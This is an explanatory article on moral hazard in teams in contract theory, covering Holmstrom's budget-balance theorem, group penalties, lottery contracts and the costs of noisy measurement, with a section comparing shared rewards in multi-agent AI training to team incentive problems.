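# Incentives and monitoring when many contributors produce one noisy result, and whether AI systems fit the theory

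## What makes it hard to reward many contributors for one result?

Moral hazard in teams arises when several people produce one result and whoever rewards them can observe the result but not what each person did. The problem belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people design agreements when some of them know things that others do not. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, survey five decades of this work. They credit Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz with observing in 1972 that incentives can weaken when a firm can measure only its workers' combined output. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, named the problem and argued that it calls for someone to run a pay scheme in which payments to the team need not add up to the value of its output.

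### A team that shares equally

In a simple example, a team of n people produces output equal to the sum of their efforts, and each unit of output is worth one unit of money. An effort of a costs the person who makes it a²/2. The team divides its output equally, so each member receives 1/n.

A member who adds a little effort raises the team's output by that amount and receives 1/n of the increase. At effort a, further effort costs the member a per unit, so the member stops at a = 1/n, where the extra cost equals the member's share of the extra output. The team as a whole receives all of the extra output, so it does best when every member continues to a = 1.

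Surplus is output minus the cost of effort. At a = 1, each member produces one unit of output at a cost of half a unit, so the surplus per member is 1/2, the best attainable. Under equal sharing, the surplus per member is 1/n − 1/(2n²). Dividing this by 1/2 gives the fraction of the best attainable surplus that the team achieves, 2/n − 1/n².

| Team size | Effort each member chooses | Surplus per member | Share of the best attainable |
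|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 | 75% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 − 1/50 = 0.18 | 36% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 − 1/200 = 0.095 | 19% |

Total output is n times 1/n, which is 1 for a team of any size, so ten people who share equally produce only as much as one person who keeps everything. All ten would be better off if everyone worked at a = 1, since each would then have a surplus of 0.5 instead of 0.095. But a member who raised a to 1 while the others did not would gain only 0.09 in pay for an extra cost of 0.495.

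The exact percentages depend on the cost of effort. If the cost were a³/3, the marginal cost at effort a would be a² instead of a, making it lower at every effort between 0 and 1. Ten members would then each choose an effort of about 0.32, and the team would keep 46% of the best surplus. The direction of the result would stay the same.

### The terms

Economists call the party that wants the result and sets the rules of reward the *principal*. The *agents* are the contributors whose choices affect the result. In the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), the principal first offers each agent a contract that depends on total output. The agents accept or refuse, and those who accept choose their efforts at the same time. The output that follows is the *joint output*, the single recorded result to which all of them contribute. Salespeople who each sell their own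 list of products to their own customers don't produce a joint output, because each person's sales are recorded separately. A manager could rank them against each other and reward the best. The chapter points out that no such contest is possible in a team, because only the joint output can be observed.

*Effort* covers any costly choice by an agent that improves the joint output. It includes long hours, and also care, checking and attention.

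*Moral hazard* is the problem that an agent may put in less effort than the principal wants when the principal can't observe that effort. It can occur with a single agent. *Free riding* occurs only in a group, when a member puts in less effort because they bear the whole burden of it but share the benefit. The drop from 1 to 1/n in the example is free riding.

*Monitoring* means collecting a signal about an individual agent's effort or contribution, for instance by having a supervisor watch one member at work. Alchian and Demsetz thought that the need for such a supervisor could explain why firms have a hierarchy. Fleckinger and colleagues object that monitoring may be expensive, and that this account doesn't explain why many corporations are owned by outside shareholders who know little about their daily operations.

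### Dilution, noise and attribution

Rewarding many contributors for one result is hard for three reasons: the reward is split among them, the result is noisy, and nobody can tell who contributed what. Discussions of team pay often conflate these problems, but they have different causes, and solving one can leave the others unsolved.

**Dilution** comes from the pay rule. The ten-person team above has no luck and no measurement error. Even if its members watched each other all day, an extra unit of effort would still earn the member who made it only a tenth of a unit under the equal split. (Embarrassment in front of colleagues might change their behaviour, but the example contains no such motive.) A different rule could remove the dilution without any information about individuals. If every member received the full value of each extra unit of output, everyone would choose a = 1. But the ten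 members would then have to receive ten units of money in total for each extra unit of output, which is worth only one.

**Noise** is whatever moves the recorded result other than effort. The principal of the ten-person team would then see

recorded result = sum of efforts + luck + recording error.

Luck affects the result itself, as when a machine breaks down or a customer goes bankrupt after the team has done its work well. Recording error is a mistake in measuring that result, such as a clerk miscounting the stock or an inspector passing a faulty part. A principal who sees only the recorded number cannot separate the two, but luck changes what the principal actually has, while recording error changes only the number and the pay based on it. A better instrument can also reduce recording error but not luck.

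Noise makes effort hard to reward even when there is only one agent. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a corporation hires an executive who either works, at a personal cost of 10, or does not. Profit is either 400 or 0, and the probability of 400 is 90% if the executive works and 50% otherwise. If the corporation initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the executive worked, seeing a profit of 400 raises that only to about 64%, because an idle executive also produces that profit half the time.

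The pay has to allow for this. Working raises the chance of the higher profit by 0.4, so the bonus for that profit must be at least 10/0.4 = 25 to cover the executive's effort cost of 10. If profit followed effort exactly, a bonus of 10 would be enough. If the corporation cannot fine the executive for a bad year, the bonus of 25 leaves the executive with an expected gain of 12.5 after the cost of effort, when a gain of 5 would have been enough to fill the post. The corporation therefore pays 7.5 more than it would if it could impose fines.

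Noise does not always weaken effort. If the equal-sharing team's output includes a random error that averages zero, each member's pay varies, but one more unit of effort still brings in 1/n on average. A member who cares only about average pay therefore still chooses 1/n. For noise to do harm in such a model, something must limit how far pay can swing. Fleckinger and colleagues describe two limits that economists commonly assume: agents who dislike risk, and a floor below which pay cannot fall.

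Recording errors can also be lopsided, with poor work sometimes passing as good. Fleckinger and colleagues show that a principal who pays for individual performance must then offer a larger bonus, and some of that money goes to agents whose work was poor.

**Attribution** is the difficulty of telling who contributed what, and it remains even when output is measured perfectly. If the ten-person team should produce 10 but produces 9.5, the principal can't tell from the total whether one member gave half the proper effort or all ten fell slightly short. Border (2004) points out in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, that deterring any one member therefore means cutting everyone's pay when output falls. Each person's cut must be large enough to outweigh what that person would gain from shirking.

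Repeated observation can average out noise without showing how much each team member contributed. Rasmusen notes that if a single agent's task were repeated 50 times, with independent luck each time, the randomness would average out and the principal could estimate the agent's effort accurately. The typical error in an average of 50 such observations is about a seventh of the error in one. A principal who observed a team 50 times would get an equally good estimate of the team's total effort, but would learn no more about how that total was divided among the members unless the membership changed from one occasion to the next.

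In the examples so far, each member's contribution is well defined because output is a sum of contributions, but output often doesn't take that form. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training teams of AI models, uses a small game in which two players choose in turn from four numbered actions. The team scores +1 if the two choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. Whether one player's choice is good depends on the other's, so no formula that adds up a separate value for each player can reproduce the score. Even a principal who saw every move would still have to decide how to define each player's contribution.

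Sometimes, though, the lack of individual information does no harm. In the model used in Fleckinger and colleagues' survey, two agents each run one project. When their efforts strongly reinforce each other, the cheapest scheme may pay a bonus only if both projects succeed. The principal then doesn't need to know which project failed. Fleckinger and colleagues call this result quite extreme and specific to its setting. They also report an objection by Halac, Kremer and Winter that such a scheme can make it a stable outcome for everyone to work hard, but also leave it stable for everyone to shirk. Individual information might then be useful for ruling out the bad outcome.

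Larger teams make several of these difficulties worse. Each member gets a smaller share of the reward, and each member's effort is a smaller part of the noisy total. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output.

### A planner, a coder and a checker

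Some AI systems have a similar arrangement. For example, one language model might plan a computer program, another write the code, and a third check and correct it. The only score is the fraction of automatic tests that the finished program passes, so the plan, the first draft and the corrections are not scored separately.

This is a *multi-agent system*, an AI system in which several models, or several copies of one model, contribute to one result. An "AI agent" here is a model that acts in several steps, whether or not it resembles the agents of economic theory. If developers use the test score to train the system and give every AI agent in it the same score, the score is a *shared reward*. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, adjusts a model to make outputs that led to high scores more likely.

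The example is close to real experiments. Deshmukh and colleagues trained a team of four small language models (a planner, an implementer, a reviewer, and a finalizer) on short Python exercises, with the final program's test score as the only reward. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses a planner, a model that queries a database, and an analyst, and scores only the team's final answer, for instance 1 for an exact match and 0.85 for a partly correct estimate.

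Suppose the program passes six tests out of ten, and the planner, the coder and the checker all receive 0.6. The score doesn't show whether the plan left out a requirement, the coder made a slip in a sound plan, or the checker broke code that worked. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the same problem in a pair of models, one that reasons and one that answers. With a shared final reward, both get the same learning signal even if one of them contributed little or did damage. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* warns that even successful runs may contain redundant or irrelevant messages, and that labeling every step of such a run as valid leaves free riding unpenalized.

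Results from teams of AI models are noisy too. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same three models can produce a good program on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The tests add noise because they may miss a fault or reject a correct program. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that as a team grows, random variation in the other agents' outputs drowns out a single agent's effect on the score.

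Developers can add something like monitoring. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a coder and a tester each receive a local reward in addition to a team reward. The coder's local reward weights the fraction of reference tests its code passes at 0.8, and whether the code builds and whether it runs at 0.1 each.

The comparison with the human team is less close in other respects. The human team split its output, so each of ten members received a tenth. A shared reward is copied, so the planner, the coder and the checker each get the full 0.6, and the developer gives up nothing extra by copying it. The reward is therefore not diluted as it was in the equal-sharing example. The developer can also read every message the models exchange, which few employers could do with their staff, but reading a message does not show how much it added to the score.

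The members of the human team held back because effort cost them a²/2, but a test score contains no such term. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, still uses the economic term "free riding", noting that one shared-reward method does not directly address it. Whether an AI agent that contributes little is free riding in the economic sense, or has simply not learned to do better, depends on whether anything in its training or use acts as a private cost.

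## Can pay tied to the joint result work when the result is measured exactly?

Pay based on an exactly measured joint output can lead every member of a team to work efficiently, but in general only if the members give up the right to divide all of it among themselves. Holmstrom made this argument in 1982. Much of the later debate concerns who should receive the money the team gives up, and what that person might do to get it.

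### The budget-balance theorem

*Budget balance* means that payments to the team always add up to exactly the value of its output. The theorem applies to teams that meet this condition and can base pay only on the joint output. In such teams, no way of dividing the output makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, in which no member can gain by changing only their own effort.

Border lists the assumptions behind the result:

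- Each of n members, where n is at least 2, chooses an effort aᵢ that nobody else observes.
- Output x depends only on these efforts, with no luck and no recording error. It rises smoothly with each member's effort, at a rate that doesn't increase.
- Member i's payoff is pay minus the cost of effort, vᵢ(aᵢ). This cost also rises smoothly, at a rate that doesn't fall. Members count money at face value, so they don't mind risk.
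- The efforts that maximize the team's surplus are all above zero.
- Member i receives sᵢ(x), which may be negative, and these payments add up to x at every level of output.

The proof is short if the payments change smoothly with output. At the efficient efforts, a little more work by member i adds exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Members look only at their own pay, so each stops where

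sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

If the efficient efforts are also an equilibrium, both equations hold. Since ∂x/∂aᵢ is positive, sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, which means each member receives the full value of an extra unit of output. These marginal shares add up to n, but budget balance requires them to add up to 1, so the efficient efforts can be an equilibrium only if the team has one member.

A team could also choose a rule with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, and Border gives a longer proof that covers those rules too. A team of three with the same output and costs as the equal-sharing example illustrates the idea. Efficient effort is 1 each, so efficient output is 3. Suppose output is 2.99. Any one member could have caused this by cutting their effort to 0.99, which saves them 0.00995 in effort costs. Since the total doesn't show who did it, deterring every member requires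 all three to lose at least 0.00995 in pay, or about 0.03 together. But under budget balance, total pay falls only as much as output, which is 0.01.

The theorem rules out full efficiency, but it doesn't establish how much a team loses. With these costs and a smooth sharing rule, each member's effort equals their marginal share of the output. These shares add up to 1, so as long as none is negative, the team produces 1 instead of the efficient 3. Dividing the output equally minimizes the total cost of effort, but the team of three still gets only 56% of the best attainable surplus.

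### A penalty for the whole team

Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider, who acts as the principal, supplies no effort and takes whatever the members don't receive. The scheme works like this:

1. The outsider works out the efficient efforts and the output x* that they produce.
2. The outsider promises each member an amount greater than the cost of that member's efficient effort. The promises add up to no more than x*. This is possible because the efficient output is worth more than the effort it takes.
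3. If output reaches x*, every member receives the promised amount. If it falls short by any amount, nobody receives anything and the outsider keeps the output.

In the team of three, x* is 3 and the outsider can promise each member a payment of 1. The table shows one member's payoff, after the cost of effort, when the other two each choose an effort of 1.

| This member's effort | Team output | Payoff under equal sharing | Payoff under the group penalty |
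|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.56 | −0.41 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

Under equal sharing, this member does best by cutting effort to 1/3. Under the group penalty, a member who cuts effort even slightly loses the whole payment of 1, and one who will miss the target anyway might as well do nothing. Working at 1 is therefore best as long as the others do the same. The calculation also holds for a team of ten or a hundred, but it depends on there being no noise.

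Nobody has to watch the members at work, as Alchian and Demsetz's supervisor would, but the outsider has to know the members' costs well enough to find the right target. If promised 1 each, the three members would also meet a target of 4, each making an effort of 4/3 at a cost of 0.89. The surplus would fall from 1.5 to 1.33, but the outsider would keep the extra unit of output, so a greedy outsider has a reason to set the target too high.

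A team could ask one of its members to stop working and become the outsider. In the ten-person team, the other nine could then work efficiently and produce 90% of the surplus that ten could achieve, compared with 19% under equal sharing. Holmstrom similarly suggested that firms that partly separate ownership from labor have an advantage over partnerships, which divide all their output among the people who work in them.

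### The outsider's interest in failure

The outsider receives nothing if the team of three produces 3, but receives 2.9 if it produces 2.9. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this creates a moral hazard of its own, which they offer as a reason such schemes are less common than active supervision, even though supervision uses resources.

鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The Failure of Hierarchical Organizations"), a Japanese review of the debate, sets out the argument. The outsider secretly offers one member slightly more than the promised pay in return for slightly less effort. In the team of three, the offer might be 1.05 for an effort of 0.9. After subtracting the 0.405 cost of effort, the bribed member gets 0.645 instead of 0.5. The outsider keeps 2.9 − 1.05 = 1.85 instead of nothing. The other two receive no pay for effort that cost them 0.5 each.

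Very little output is lost, and nearly all of the outsider's gain comes out of the two honest members' pay. Giving the outsider a share of success doesn't remove the temptation to bribe a member. If each member were promised only 0.6, the outsider would keep 1.2 when the team succeeded, but could keep about 2.3 by bribing one member with slightly more than 0.6. In general, the bribe costs about as much as the pay that member would have received, and the outsider avoids paying everyone else. Members who expect such a deal have no reason to work.

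鵜野 also covers Martin Gaynor's 1989 reply that members can often see the output too. Luck plays no part in the model, so any shortfall would reveal a deal, and the members could dismiss the outsider. Competition from other people willing to take the job would also keep the outsider honest. Alternatively, the members could pay the outsider a fixed fee, so that the outsider would gain nothing from failure.

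Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller objected in 1992 that if members can dismiss the outsider, they can threaten to do so unless they get the forfeited output back, and the penalty then no longer deters them. When luck affects output, a shortfall doesn't prove that there was a bribe. Workers also can't always check the result. In 1988, the chemical company Du Pont introduced a plan that tied pay in its fibers division to a profit target. A union representative complained that management had many ways to adjust the accounts and asked how workers would know whether they had reached the target.

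Hammond and Miller also asked who would receive the forfeited output if the outsider had only a fixed fee. Gaynor had suggested a charity, but a charity that gained from the team's failure would have the same reason to bribe a member. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because the scheme avoids the danger only if the recipient can't reach the members or someone destroys the output. If the members were supposed to destroy it themselves, they would all prefer to share it once it existed. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that they need an outsider because they can't trust themselves to give up an output that is only slightly too low.

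An outsider who takes no bribes may still hesitate to punish everyone. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a principal who doesn't want to punish people for a failure they didn't cause. In their model, at most one member can be truly responsible for a failure. The principal can't tell which one, so it punishes nobody. The members foresee this and don't contribute. Naming one member in advance as responsible can solve the problem, but only if the principal can't punish the others and the others will help when the responsible member asks.

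### Other equilibria and the limits on what members can lose

Under the group penalty, efficient effort is an equilibrium, but so is no effort. If two members of the team of three do nothing, the third would have to choose an effort of 3 to reach the target. That would cost 4.5 and earn 1, so the third does nothing either. All three would be better off at the efficient equilibrium, but none of them can move the team there alone. Li and Schnedler remark that Holmstrom's model implicitly assumes that members coordinate their efforts.

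The team can also meet its target in equilibrium with a very uneven division of work. Suppose two members each choose 1.4 and the third chooses 0.2. Output is 3, and all three receive 1. After the cost of effort, each hard worker nets 0.02 and the third member nets 0.98. Neither hard worker can gain by cutting back, because they would then have nothing. The team's surplus is 1.02 instead of 1.5, but the outsider sees only that output has reached 3 and has no reason to suspect that the work was divided unevenly.

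A gentler rule can remove these equilibria if members have enough wealth. Study notes titled *Holmstrom (1999)* describe a version of the scheme in which each member's pay falls by one unit for every unit of output below the target. In the team of three, each member receives x − 2 whenever output x is 3 or less. A member who cuts effort now bears the full value of the lost output, so each member's best effort is 1 even if the other two do nothing.

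This scheme is difficult to use because each member's pay, x − 2, can be negative. If nobody works, each member owes the outsider 2, which is twice their normal pay. In the ten-person team, each would owe 9. Equivalently, each member could pay this money at the start and then receive the full value of the output. 鵜野 mentions such bonds as another way around the theorem, but notes that members may not be able to afford them.

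Economists call a floor on pay *limited liability*. If the floor is zero, everybody shirking becomes an equilibrium again. A member who worked at 1 while the others shirked would raise output only to 1, still receive nothing, and be 0.5 worse off because of the effort. The original group penalty never takes more than a member's promised pay, so it doesn't require members to have wealth, but it doesn't rule out everybody shirking.

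The gentler rule doesn't stop bribery either. A member who cuts effort from 1 to 0.9 loses 0.1 in pay but saves 0.095 in effort, so a bribe of just over 0.005 is enough. The outsider gains 0.2. A bribe of just over 0.5 would persuade the member to do nothing, and the outsider would still gain almost 1.5 after paying the bribe.

### Punishing members at random

The theorem assumes that members don't mind risk. Rasmusen shows that if they dislike it enough, or have enough to lose, the team can reach efficient effort and still divide all of its output among its members. When output reaches the target, they share it in the normal way. When it falls short, a lottery decides who gets what. He compares two such lotteries, in which w is the most that anyone can make a member pay:

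- In the *scapegoat* contract, one randomly chosen member receives nothing and pays w. The others divide the output and this payment.
- In the *massacre* contract, every member except one, chosen at random, receives nothing and pays w. The remaining member takes the output and all of these payments.

Each contract satisfies budget balance, since whatever one member loses, another receives. If the team of three misses its target and produces x, a member's average pay is x/3 in either lottery, the same as under equal sharing. A member who cared only about the average would shirk just as much as under equal sharing, but one who dislikes risk values the lottery at less than its average. This loss in value deters shirking, as forfeited money does in Holmstrom's scheme. If everyone chooses the efficient effort, the lottery never takes place and nobody bears any risk.

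The wealth this requires depends on how strongly the members dislike risk. The table gives the smallest w at which efficient effort becomes an equilibrium in the team of three, where normal pay is 1. The first column measures this dislike as the amount a member would pay to avoid a coin toss to win or lose one unit. As in Rasmusen's model, this amount doesn't change with the member's wealth. Unlike his model, the example treats the cost of effort as money, which keeps the efficient effort at 1.

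| Amount a member would pay to avoid the coin toss | Wealth needed, scapegoat | Wealth needed, massacre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.15 | 0.77 |

Members who strongly dislike risk need no wealth under the massacre contract, because the chance of losing their pay is enough to deter them. Members who would give up only 0.05 to avoid the coin toss must each be able to lose about three-quarters of their normal pay on top of the pay itself. Under the scapegoat contract, they must be able to lose more than twice their normal pay.

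Rasmusen proves that if any budget-balancing contract can support efficient effort in a team of n identical members, the massacre contract can too. It puts the greatest possible probability, (n − 1)/n, on the worst payment and the rest on the best one. No other division with the same average is as risky, so none is as unattractive to someone thinking of shirking. He adds that this result depends on production involving no luck. If output sometimes fell short despite everyone's efforts, the massacre contract would punish many innocent people, and its advantage might disappear.

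These contracts don't give an outsider an interest in failure, but they share some of the group penalty's other weaknesses. There may be worse equilibria, because a member who expects a colleague to shirk may not choose the efficient effort. And if the members learn that output is low before they draw lots, they will all prefer to cancel the lottery and divide the pay equally, which gives the same average pay without the risk. Rasmusen proposes drawing lots immediately, or after the members have chosen their efforts but before anyone knows the output, so that the winners will refuse to change the agreement. A massacre leaves only one winner, so this protection then requires a rule that changes need everyone's consent. Drawing lots early also gives a winner who can still spoil the output a reason to do so.

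If members don't mind risk, the team needs another way to deter shirking while keeping all of its output. Rasmusen suggests that even inaccurate observations of individual effort could sometimes be enough, for example if the member whose observed effort is closest to the efficient level receives everything. *How to share it out* (2017) also finds a solution to Holmstrom's problem, using a noisy ranking of the members' efforts, so the team needs some evidence of who worked harder than whom but doesn't have to measure how much each person did.

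## What does measurement error cost when pay depends on the joint result?

Measurement error makes it more expensive to pay for a joint result, for two reasons. First, people who dislike risk want compensation when their pay depends on luck. Second, if limited liability protects people from fines, as in the example of the executive, their bonuses usually have to exceed the cost of their effort. Only the first reason applies to a wealthy but cautious member, who could pay a fine, and only the second applies to a member who doesn't mind risk but has no savings to pay one.

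### The cost of risk

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, derives the standard contract for one agent. It extends easily to a team. Suppose n members produce

recorded output = sum of efforts + noise,

where the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a variance of V. An effort of a costs a member ca²/2. The principal pays each member a fixed amount plus b for every unit of recorded output, and economists call b the slope of the contract. The principal doesn't mind risk and is free to break the budget.

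A member's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that the member would value as highly as the risky pay, after the cost of effort. With the preferences usually assumed in this model, it is

average pay − ca²/2 − rb²V/2,

where r measures how strongly the member dislikes risk. The last term is the risk premium. It grows with the square of the slope because the variance of the member's pay is b²V.

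The best slope follows in three steps:

1. Each member adds effort until its marginal cost, ca, equals b. Effort is therefore b/c.
2. The principal sets the fixed amount just high enough for members to accept. The principal therefore ends up bearing the members' effort costs and risk premiums, and does best by maximizing the total surplus. Per member, this is b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²V/2.
3. The surplus is greatest where 1/c − b/c − rbV = 0, which gives b = 1/(1 + rcV).

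At this slope, the surplus per member is b/(2c). Without noise, the best slope would be 1 and the surplus per member would be 1/(2c), so b is also the fraction of that surplus that the team achieves.

If each member adds independent luck with variance s², and recording adds an error with variance t², then V = ns² + t². The table uses rcs² = 0.25 and t = 0. The first value would fit, for example, members with c = 1 and s = 1 who would each pay about 0.12 to avoid winning or losing one unit on a coin toss.

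| Team size | Best slope b, and share of ideal surplus | Total pay per extra unit of output | Share of ideal surplus under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.02 |

Breaking the budget helps at every team size, but it recovers little in large teams. The principal could still get the ideal effort from a team of 16 by setting the slope at 1. With c = 1, each member would then produce a surplus of 0.5 before risk but would need a risk premium of 2. At the best slope of 0.2, the premium falls to 0.08. Most of the loss in a team of this size comes from work the principal no longer finds worth asking for.

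In each of the three teams, total pay rises by more than one unit when output rises by one. The principal therefore loses money when luck raises output and gains when luck lowers it, so it benefits from failure, like the outsider who collects a group penalty. The fixed amounts also have to be negative, which means members pay the principal at the start, and those without savings couldn't accept the contract. In the team of four, each member would pay 0.75 and then receive half of the recorded output, which averages 2.

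When members' luck also adds noise, recording error lowers the best slope less for a large team than for a single worker. Suppose the record in the table also contains an error with rct² = 1. The best slope for one person falls from 0.80 to 0.44, but for a team of 100 it falls only from 0.038 to 0.037, because the members' combined luck adds far more noise than the recording error. An instrument that removed the error would therefore nearly double the surplus of the single worker but barely change that of the team of 100. If recording error were the only noise, the best slope would be the same for a team of any size.

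The formula also treats effort as a single activity. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) let an agent divide attention among several activities. They find that the incentive for one activity should be weaker when the activities competing with it for attention are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. If a factory counts units accurately but doesn't measure their quality, a slope based only on the error in the count may be too high.

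### Group penalties when luck affects output

A principal can instead use a group penalty, paying members only if recorded output reaches a target. When recorded output is noisy, a team can miss the target despite full effort or meet it despite shirking.

In a team of four with c = 1, efficient effort is 1 each and efficient output is 4. If the noise in total output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, extra effort raises the chance of meeting the target by at most 0.4 per unit, the height of the curve at its peak. A payment of 1 for meeting the target therefore can't get more than 0.4 units of effort from anyone, wherever the principal sets the target. For efficient effort, each member must stand to lose at least 2.5 if the team misses the target.

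The principal can make it less likely that an honest team misses the target by lowering the target, but must then raise the penalty:

| Target | Penalty per member needed for efficient effort | Chance that an honest team misses | Average penalty paid by an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 16% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 2.3% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 226 | 0.13% | 0.30 |

If members don't mind risk and can afford the penalty, every row supports efficient effort. The principal can return the average penalty through higher fixed pay, so nobody is worse off on average. With a target of 4 or 3, there is also a second equilibrium in which everyone does almost nothing. Unlike the noiseless scheme, a target of 2 or 1 rules this out, because even when the others shirk, extra effort has a good enough chance of sparing a member the much larger penalty.

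Holmström's lecture describes a result by James Mirrlees for a single agent who dislikes risk. If the noise is normally distributed, the principal can come as close as it likes to the outcome it could get by observing effort, by making targets ever more lenient and penalties for missing them ever harsher. The same logic extends to team members who dislike risk, since each of them shifts the average of the same bell curve. The scheme works because very low results are strong evidence of shirking. In the team of four, a result of 1 is about 12 times as likely if one member did nothing as if all four worked, and a result of 0 is about 33 times as likely.

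Mirrlees' scheme requires that people's utility have no lower limit, so that a penalty can always be made worse. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) instead restricts pay to a range, because there are limits to what the agent can lose and the principal can pay.

The scheme also needs an accurate description of very rare errors. Suppose that once in 200 records a clerk mistakenly enters a result far below its true value. An honest team facing the target of 1 would then miss it about 0.6% of the time instead of 0.13%. The average penalty would rise from 0.30 to about 1.4, which is more than each member's average output. A principal could easily overlook a mistake this rare when estimating V.

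Group penalties are much easier to use when luck has a lower limit. Suppose four members produce 4 at full effort, and luck adds between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A recorded output below 4 then means that someone shirked, so a team that makes full effort is never penalized. A member who cuts effort slightly saves almost as much as the cut, while the chance of detection rises by the full amount of the cut. Losing a payment of 1 is therefore enough to deter the cut. If luck ranged from 0 to 3, the loss would have to be 3. Holmström uses the one-agent version of this case to show that full efficiency is possible despite noise, provided that good effort is never punished.

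In practice, people can adjust their effort as they go. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target who, near the end of the month, has already met it or sees that it is out of reach, and so may hold sales back for the next month. Under a linear contract, one more sale earns the same amount at any time. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that when an agent can respond to results in this way, a linear contract can be the best possible contract under suitable assumptions about preferences and luck. This is a stronger reason to use the formula for b than its simplicity.

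### Bonuses when fines are impossible

Limited liability makes noise costly even to people who don't mind risk. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest case, a project that either succeeds or fails. The principal values success at 1 and failure at 0. Each agent either works, at a cost, or doesn't. The principal can promise an agent a share of the value of success but can't make anyone pay after a failure.

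As with the executive's bonus, the smallest share that makes an agent work, given what the others do, is

agent's share = effort cost / effect on the success probability.

Suppose that success has probability 0.9k/n when k of n agents work, and that each agent's effort costs 0.1/n. Each working agent then adds 0.9/n to the probability, so the principal must promise each of them a share of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. This share doesn't depend on n, because a larger team reduces the cost of an agent's effort and its effect on the project by the same factor.

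After promising k shares of one ninth, the principal gains on average

(1 − k/9) × 0.9k/n = 0.1k(9 − k)/n.

In a team of n agents, where n is at least five, the principal gains the most when four or five of them work, and that gain is 2/n. If it promised shares to nine agents, it would give away the whole value of success. But if it could see who worked, it would pay each agent only the 0.1/n that the effort cost. All n agents would then work, and the principal would gain 0.8 regardless of team size.

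In a team of 100, the principal employs at most five agents and gains 0.02 instead of 0.8, and the project succeeds 4.5% of the time instead of 90%. Every idle agent could add nine times as much value as its effort would cost, but the principal would have to pay it more than that cost. An agent who shirked while four others worked would still collect one ninth of the value whenever the project succeeded. To get an agent to work, the principal has to leave it as well off as that shirker. Economists call this surplus above the cost of effort a *rent*.

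The principal could recover this rent by charging entry fees to agents with enough wealth. Limited liability rules out these fees, so the principal saves on rent by leaving useful agents idle.

Errors in recording success add to the principal's costs. Suppose the principal pays according to a record that is wrong 10% of the time, whether the project succeeded or failed. An agent's work now raises the probability of a recorded success by only 0.72/n, so the required share rises from 0.111 to 0.139. The principal also pays this larger share for the one in ten failures recorded as successes.

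| Team size | Principal's gain, accurate record | Agents motivated, 10% errors | Principal's gain, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.144 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Once the team has 58 members, the principal does best by motivating nobody. Because of errors in the record, the principal pays a bonus of 0.139 by mistake 10% of the time, which costs about 0.014 per agent. Each agent in a team this large adds too little to cover that cost.

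All of this damage comes from failures recorded as successes. If 10% of successes were recorded as failures but no failures were recorded as successes, the principal would have to promise a share of 0.123 instead of 0.111, but would pay it 10% less often, so average pay wouldn't change. A principal who pays bonuses to agents with limited liability should therefore spend more on catching false successes than on finding missed ones. If agents dislike risk, missed successes would also be costly, because they make honest agents' pay less certain.

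### Complementary and substitutable efforts

In the example so far, every agent adds the same amount to the success probability however many others work. Efforts are *complements* if one agent's work adds more when others work too, and *substitutes* if it adds less. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a principal who sees only the team's outcome, which depends on chance and on the combination of hidden efforts.

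The table illustrates the difference with two agents. It assumes that each agent's effort costs 0.1 and that the project succeeds with probability 0.75 if both work and never succeeds if neither does. If the principal could observe effort, it would have both agents work in every row and gain 0.55.

| Success probability if only one works | Share each needs if both are to work | Principal's gain, both work | Principal's gain, one works |
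|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.375 (efforts simply add up) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 0.25 (complements) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0 (both are essential) | 0.13 | 0.55 | none |

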